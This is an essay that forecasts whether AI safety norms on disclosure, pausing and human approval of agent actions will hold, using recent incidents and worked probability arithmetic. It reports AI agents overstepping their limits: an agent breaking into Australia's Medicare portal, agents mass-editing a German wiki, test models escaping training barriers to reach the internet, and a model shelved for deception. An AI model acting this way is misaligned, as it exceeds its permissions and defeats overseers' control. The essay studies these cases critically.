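On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government released to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible 29 days after that, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

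OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. The delay did more political damage than the breach itself. The government now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One suggestion is a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These plans are for 2027 and do not yet bind companies. OpenAI apologised, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

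### Agents with access to email and money

The incidents led OpenAI to change how it trains its models, but companies still sold agents to the public. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, as *Fortune* (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects, and can start doing so without being asked. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

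Anthropic's approval figures come from programmers and may not apply to consumers. A programmer can often undo a bad edit because the project keeps earlier versions, but nobody can unsend an email. Consumers may also be less able to recognize a risky request. But "Pay $340 to this shop?" is easier to judge than a line of code, and people may read it more carefully.

Official advice was still cautious. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued guidance on "careful adoption" of agents, which tickasme's *The Guardians Can't Keep Up* sums up as a request to slow down. The injunctive norm (what people are expected to do) had therefore changed much less than what users were doing.

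### Whether this is normalization of deviance

Vaughan's concept applies only when an organisation departs from its own standard. NASA departed from the original joint design, and its engineers recorded each departure. Rehberger's general charge fits the concept less closely, because some vendors may never have had a rule that a person must check the model's output. Launching without a safeguard can be reckless, but a vendor that never required the safeguard hasn't departed from its own standard.

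Claude Code's original default was a standard, and Anthropic's usage data recorded users departing from it. Many of them fit Rehberger's description, because they approved prompts on the grounds that approving had worked last time. Anthropic's own decision fits less well, since the company tested the replacement, auto mode, against planted dangers and published the results. But part of its reasoning resembles NASA's. It compared auto mode mainly with what users were actually doing, which was approving 97% of prompts, rather than with the attentive review that the original default assumed. Almost any working replacement would look like progress in that comparison, because people had already stopped following the standard.

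The closest match to Vaughan's account is an incident that OpenAI did not disclose. From mid-May 2026, its agents took over a German wiki about coding and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*). It explained that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Vaughan likewise describes how recurring damage became routine and stopped counting as news. The match is incomplete because OpenAI did not treat the agents' behaviour as acceptable and was tightening its controls. OpenAI also said it was "past time" to define when it shares such incidents, so there was no disclosure standard to breach. Outside researchers documented the edits, so the public record did not depend on OpenAI alone.

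In mid-September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

### Declared relaxation: Utah's prescribing pilot

In undeclared drift, people stop carrying out a check that officially stays the same. In declared relaxation, an organisation says in advance which check it will reduce, and when. An example of declared relaxation is a state-approved pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

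To estimate how many errors can be caught at each stage, suppose that each patient gets one prescription, 2% of prescriptions are wrong, and the physician recognises every error. Suppose also that the service later issues 200 prescriptions a week and the physician samples 20 of them.

| Stage | Prescriptions | Expected errors | Errors found | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 2 | 2 | Before treatment |
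| Patients 101 to 500 | 400 | 8 | 8 | After the decision |
| Each later week | 200 | 4 | 0.4 | After the decision |

Only the first stage reliably protects the patient concerned. In the last stage, an average of 3.6 of the 4 weekly errors go unseen, and the sample contains no errors in about two weeks out of three (0.98^20 is about 67%). The physician can still use the samples to detect whether the system is getting worse, but only slowly. If the error rate doubled to 4%, it would usually take about half a year of samples to tell the rise from chance.

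The early stages are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if none of the 500 reviews found an error, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, or more than one wrong prescription a week at the assumed volume. The physician may also miss errors. One as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would find one or two of the ten errors expected among the first 500 patients.

This schedule may be good enough for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and a mistake will rarely be serious. It would be far too weak for drugs that can kill. The declaration lets an outsider do this arithmetic and object before the checks are reduced, which nobody could do when Claude Code users switched off their permission prompts one at a time.

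### The case for loosening, and the record that would support it

A check that people approve without reading protects nobody, and it can do harm by making a product look supervised. It also pushes people to bypass permission checks entirely, which is worse. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to do this. The automatic checks have improved. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

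This is a good reason to replace the approval prompt on every command, but a weaker one for removing people from decisions that are rare, irreversible and easy to understand, which the tester study did not examine. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Loosening has been earned if the organisation can produce a record with these contents:

- how often the old and new checks each catch planted errors, measured on ordinary users doing their own work
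- the number of serious errors per thousand actions, by type of action, with an outsider able to verify the count
- the error rate at which the stricter check returns, fixed before the loosening begins
- every known incident and near miss, with the dates on which it happened, someone found it, and those affected were told
- a comparison with the original standard as well as the latest one.

Anthropic has published a version of the first item, using testers instead of ordinary users. It also applies the third within a single session, by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks by its classifier. OpenAI did poorly on the fourth, taking 83 days to notify the Medicare portal's operators. Other industries have had to decide who must report incidents, to whom, and whether reporting is compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on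 nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical fields and treats these as separate design choices. Compulsory reporting seems important here, because companies would otherwise decide for themselves whether to report incidents that embarrass them.

### The case record for human approval

These answers use the reversed questions, as for the developers' safety commitments.

1. Default: weakening. Claude Code asked about every command and file change until August 2026, and now asks only in some cases unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise.

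2. Visibility: high for a product's default, very low for what users do with it. The figures on approvals and bypassed checks exist because Anthropic chose to publish them.

3. Dependence: it increasingly works against the norm. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt.

4. Timing: the norm came first. Approval was the default in Claude Code before most users had the habit of letting agents work alone.

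5. Enforcement: weak for ordinary software. Utah can set conditions for prescribing because the pilot needs its approval, and Australia's planned regulator would police developers, not users who click through prompts.

6. Retreat: mixed. OpenAI tightened its controls on agents in training after the incidents, while approval of each action in Claude Code has given way to automatic review, which Anthropic is extending to its other products.

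## How to forecast whether an AI safety norm will hold

Most of the evidence about which practices last comes from consumer technology, not from rules that restrain AI developers. A forecaster can apply it to AI safety norms by treating the breach of a norm as the practice. For example, if developers start releasing models without test results and nobody stops them, that practice has spread and the norm has failed. This method works only as far as AI development resembles the earlier cases, and the two differ in at least five ways.

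### How AI safety norms differ from the privacy cases

Millions of websites track visitors, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so critics can watch them closely and they can negotiate with one another. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers at a staff meeting. But cookies also depended on a few companies, and the privacy rule failed almost everywhere because two browser makers, Netscape and Microsoft, ignored it. Having few developers therefore helps a norm only slightly and makes sweeping success or failure more likely. The group is also growing. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of the reports that developers publish about their models, covers nine developers, two of them Chinese.

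Harm from AI may also be rare and sudden, while tracking does small, frequent harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face announced the July break-in days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI paused some training the following month. An incident like this can revive a norm quickly, but a quiet period between incidents can look like proof of safety, as it did at NASA. The pressure may also ease once a company has fixed the immediate problem. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers, and that the models found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

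Many people who work on AI believe in the norms that restrain it. This makes the norms more likely to hold, because staff can refuse work, inform the press or leave. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's talk of a pause followed staff resignations and warnings from former researchers. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to slow down, since it was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Staff objections can also fail, as when one Morton Thiokol manager's alarm about the shuttle's seals did not stop the launches.

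Governments take a stronger interest in advanced AI than they did in cookies. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #77* that the limited preview gave the government time to assess the model before its public launch on 9 July. Government interest makes testing before release more likely to last, but it does less to sustain publication, because a government can keep its findings secret. A government can also want what a norm forbids, as police forces wanted facial recognition. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks.

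AI companies also change their practices faster. Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies more than five years after announcing it, while Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code about five months after launching it. Norms that depend on particular tests or thresholds are less likely to hold when practices change this fast, because the tests or thresholds can be out of date before anyone enforces them. Fast change also limits how far ahead a forecast is useful. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. If so, evidence from cookies might still help with a forecast for 2027, but probably not with one for 2035.

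### Whether adoption in safety-critical areas is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will change that quickly. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that building products with new AI methods and getting people to use those products both take much longer than inventing the methods, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

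One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The model had used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, and a prescription is a sign that somebody already suspected an infection. Regulators reinforce this caution by requiring evidence before hospitals can use such products.

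This suggests that human checks should last longest where mistakes are serious and a regulator can refuse permission. Utah's prescribing pilot fits this pattern, because it began with a physician approving every prescription. Consumer agents fit it less well, because millions of people opened accounts with Meta's Muse within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that having an account doesn't mean relying on the product. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Hours of use matter for the economic effects, but an agent can send money to the wrong person in a single action.

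Slow adoption also offers little protection against harm that doesn't depend on adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, don't depend on adoption either. The argument from slow adoption therefore supports norms about using AI in medicine or aviation much more than norms about training it.

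Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies stop competing to cut corners on safety once regulation makes them bear the consequences. Their example is Cruise, a driverless car company that fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. If a norm is expensive to keep, a forecaster should therefore give more weight to whether it has an enforcer than the ten earlier practices suggest.

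### Writing the norm as a claim

A forecast needs a claim that can be proven false by a set date. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The prediction was perceptive, but it gave no deadline, so nobody could have shown it was wrong if Anthropic had kept the promise.

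A claim can also be so narrow that it leaves out what the forecaster wants to know. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam results are weak evidence of whether AI can replace professional workers.

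A forecast about a safety norm should name the companies and conduct it covers and state what evidence would settle it. It should also cover the ways developers have weakened their commitments. If only breaches count, a company that rewrites its rule just before breaking the original will appear to have kept the norm. The forecaster should therefore save a copy of the original rule and judge later conduct against it.

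### Choosing cases and a starting probability

The comparison cases should include norms that held and norms that failed, all of which placed similar burdens on the people who had to follow them. Choosing the cases before looking up their outcomes makes it harder to pick cases that suit a theory.

The share of cases in which the norm failed gives a starting probability, but only if the cases weren't selected by outcome. Four of the ten earlier practices spread, but this doesn't mean that a contested practice has a 40% chance of spreading, because the ten were chosen to allow a comparison. Known cases of commitments by AI developers probably overrepresent broken ones, because watchdogs write about broken promises, while a company that quietly keeps one gets little attention.

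### Adjusting for a signal

A forecaster can then use the counts from the ten practices to adjust the starting probability. Suppose the forecaster gives a new practice a 60% chance of spreading, then learns that the people affected can't see it. Three of the four practices that spread were hidden in this way, compared with one of the six that companies withdrew or reworked.

1. Add one imaginary practice with the signal and one without it to each group. The shares become 4 of 6 and 2 of 8. This keeps a handful of cases from producing certainty.
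2. Divide the first share by the second: (4/6) / (2/8) = 2.67. The signal is 2.67 times as common among practices that spread.
3. Turn the starting probability into odds: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
4. Multiply the odds by the ratio: 1.5 × 2.67 = 4.
5. Turn the odds back into a probability: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

The same steps give these results for each signal on its own:

| Signal | Spread | Withdrawn or reworked | Ratio | 60% becomes |
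|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default at the start | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.95 | 59% |
| Hidden from those affected | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 2.67 | 80% |
| Income or work depended on it before anyone enforced a rule | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 6.67 | 91% |
| No outside enforcer able and willing to act | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Retreat worded as a pause | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Loud public protest | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.57 | 46% |

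The arithmetic doesn't show whether a signal makes sense. Taken literally, the fourth row means that a practice is less likely to spread if nobody can punish it. That result comes from companies that gave up practices they hardly needed, so it shouldn't lower the estimated chance that a profitable practice will spread.

### Correlated signals and small numbers

Multiplying the ratios for two signals assumes they are independent within each group. If the new practice is both hidden and something people depend on, multiplying gives 2.67 × 6.67 = 17.8, which raises a probability of 60% to 96%. But the two signals tend to occur together, as they did with tracking pixels.

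Counting the practices that had both signals is safer. Three of the four that spread had both, and none of the six others did. With the same additions, the ratio is (4/6) / (1/8) = 5.3, and the result is 89%. Multiplying had made the odds more than three times too high. The ratio of 5.3 is slightly less than the ratio for dependence alone, so these cases provide no evidence that being hidden makes a practice more likely to spread once people depend on it.

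Ten cases also leave a lot of uncertainty about the ratios themselves. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible frequency of a signal in each group as equally likely, the counts for hidden practices give a 90% range for the ratio from about 1 to about 13. The 80% in the worked example could then be anything from 60%, which would mean the signal is worthless, to 95%. For dependence, the range runs from about 2 to more than 100, so dependence probably matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

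These ranges don't account for errors in classifying the cases or for differences between consumer technology and AI. For example, if Google's new glasses sell well and Glass moves to the group that spread, the ratio for hidden practices falls from 2.67 to 2. A cautious forecaster can use the square root of a ratio, which halves the signal's strength on a logarithmic scale. For dependence, that reduces the ratio from 6.67 to 2.6 and raises a starting probability of 60% to 79% instead of 91%. The square root is a rule of thumb, and no data support that exact discount.

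The forecasts for the three norms all run to 31 December 2027. Their probabilities are the author's judgment, informed by this arithmetic.

### Publishing test results before release

The claim is that in 2027 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will publish safety test results by the day of release for at least 80% of their new models. A release counts if the company offers the public a general-purpose model, or a new mode of one such as Google's Deep Think, and announces new benchmark scores for it. The results must cover at least one severe risk, such as cyberattacks.

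The best comparison is the companies' own record. Free Systems lists 14 reports on models that the three companies released between January and September 2026. If Deep Think is counted as the only lapse, the rate is 1 in 15. Adding one to both the number of lapses and the number of reports makes it 2 in 17, or about 12%. If the companies make 20 releases in 2027 and each has a 12% chance of a lapse, the chance of four or fewer lapses is about 92%.

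That is probably too high. The index lists only models that have a report, so it can't show how often companies released a model without one. It is also incomplete, omitting, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google launched in May 2026 according to Kapoor and Narayanan. That model may still have had a report, but a scorer should take the list of releases from the companies' announcements. Lapses also aren't independent, because a change in one company's policy would affect all its later releases.

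Other evidence favours the norm. Publishing is a small sacrifice compared with pausing, and few people earn money from withholding results. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report covered a model it had not released, which goes further than the norm requires. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people who disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance support both transparency from developers and independent audits. The author's forecast is 85%. The claim doesn't cover the quality of the results, so the norm could pass this test even if reports became less informative.

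### Pausing when safeguards are missing

OpenAI's framework still requires adequate safeguards while the company develops a model that has reached the framework's "Critical" level. The claim is that this rule will still be in force at the end of 2027, with no exception for what competitors do, and that nobody will have produced documents or an official finding showing that OpenAI broke it. The claim concerns OpenAI because Anthropic has already withdrawn its general promise to pause.

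The comparison cases are six commitments that became hard to keep. Five weakened: xAI's honesty threshold, OpenAI's limit on releasing risky models, OpenAI's safeguard against misalignment, Anthropic's security standard and Anthropic's promise to pause. OpenAI disputes that its treatment of the misalignment safeguard broke any rule. It at least partly kept the sixth commitment, the Critical rule, when it paused some training in August 2026. Adding one to both the kept and weakened counts gives two kept out of eight, or a 25% chance that the norm holds.

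Companies had a financial reason to weaken all six commitments, so the starting figure already includes this pressure. Applying the table's ratio for dependence to reduce the estimate further would count that pressure twice.

There is some reason to raise the estimate. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. This is better evidence than the August pause that OpenAI will make a sacrifice because of how a model behaves. But cancelling one release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. It also confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported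 it, so outsiders might not learn of a case in which the company released a model despite similar behavior.

OpenAI is revising the framework that contains the rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together and for government measures that change their incentives. A shared limit might be safer than one company's promise, but OpenAI could also use the lack of a shared limit as a reason to weaken its own rule.

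A forecast can account for sudden harm by estimating the rule's chance of surviving with and without an incident. Suppose there is an even chance of another serious public incident by the end of 2027. If the rule has a 50% chance of surviving with an incident and a 20% chance without one, its overall chance is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, which is the author's forecast. All three inputs are guesses, but listing them makes it easier for someone who disagrees to identify which ones they dispute.

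### Human approval of agents' consequential actions

To test the third claim, a tester opens new accounts at the end of 2027 with OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude app and keeps the default settings. The tester connects an email account and a means of payment, then asks each agent to arrange a dinner that involves writing to a stranger and paying a $100 deposit. The norm holds if at least two of the three ask for approval immediately before sending the email and again immediately before making the payment. A product that can't send the email or can't make the payment counts as not asking, because it no longer provides evidence that the norm guides working agents.

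Here the competing practice is letting agents act without approval, and a fair starting point is an even chance that it becomes the default. People already depend on it, including companies that run agents overnight. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by the discounted ratio of 2.6 gives odds of 2.6 to 1, or a 72% chance that the practice becomes the default.

That figure rises because Anthropic has already changed the default in Claude Code and announced the same change for most of its apps, and because Dots can start tasks without being asked. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this outcome. They argue that requiring a person to review every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe product outcompetes the safer one. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with the first possibility. The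 author therefore gives the norm a 20% chance of holding.

A norm covering only payments would have a better chance of holding, perhaps 50%, because a request to spend $100 is easy to understand and a mistake is obvious to the customer. If the norm fails, people could still supervise agents in other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and designs that make actions reversible.

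### What would change the forecasts

Writing down in advance how a forecast would change makes it harder to explain away bad news later. The revised probabilities in the table are also the author's judgment.

| Norm | Forecast | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | 85% | A law or common standard requires results on the day of release: 93% | Congress overrides state AI laws without adding a disclosure rule: 70% |
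| Pausing without safeguards | 35% | OpenAI finishes revising its framework and keeps the rule: 55% | A rival releases a comparable model without strong safeguards, and OpenAI keeps its schedule: 20% |
| Human approval | 20% | Vendors have to refund purchases that customers didn't approve: 40% | OpenAI or Meta advertises payments without approval: 8% |

Some events would settle a claim. For example, the second claim fails if OpenAI adds an exception for competitors to its Critical rule, even if the company never uses the exception.

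The revised forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must also average to the original forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress overrides the state laws, which would reduce the first forecast from 85% to 70%. If Congress doesn't override them, the forecast must rise to about 89%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 89% is about 85%. A forecaster who would leave it at 85% has made a mistake in at least one of these figures.

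### Scoring the forecasts

In January 2028, two people who didn't make the forecasts should separately judge each claim, using saved copies of the companies' rules and announcements. If a company disputes what its rule required, they should use the wording that was public when the forecast was made. If the judges disagree, a third person should decide, and the record should show that the result was disputed.

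The forecasts can then be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome, counting a norm that held as 1 and one that failed as 0. Lower is better. If developers keep publishing test results and the other two norms fail, the score is (0.15² + 0.35² + 0.20²) / 3, or about 0.06. If all three go the other way, it is about 0.60. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

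Three forecasts are too few to tell skill from luck. Even if all three probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one norm goes against the forecast. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because one serious incident could strengthen all three norms.

A better test would be to ask the same questions about each developer separately and repeat them every six months. If someone made 40 independent forecasts at 80%, about 32 should come true, and 26 or fewer would be good evidence of overconfidence. Forecasts about the same few companies aren't independent, so it would take more than 40 of them to provide equally good evidence. The forecaster should keep every earlier version with its date, because a forecast revised to 95% the week before the outcome is little evidence of what anyone could have known a year earlier.
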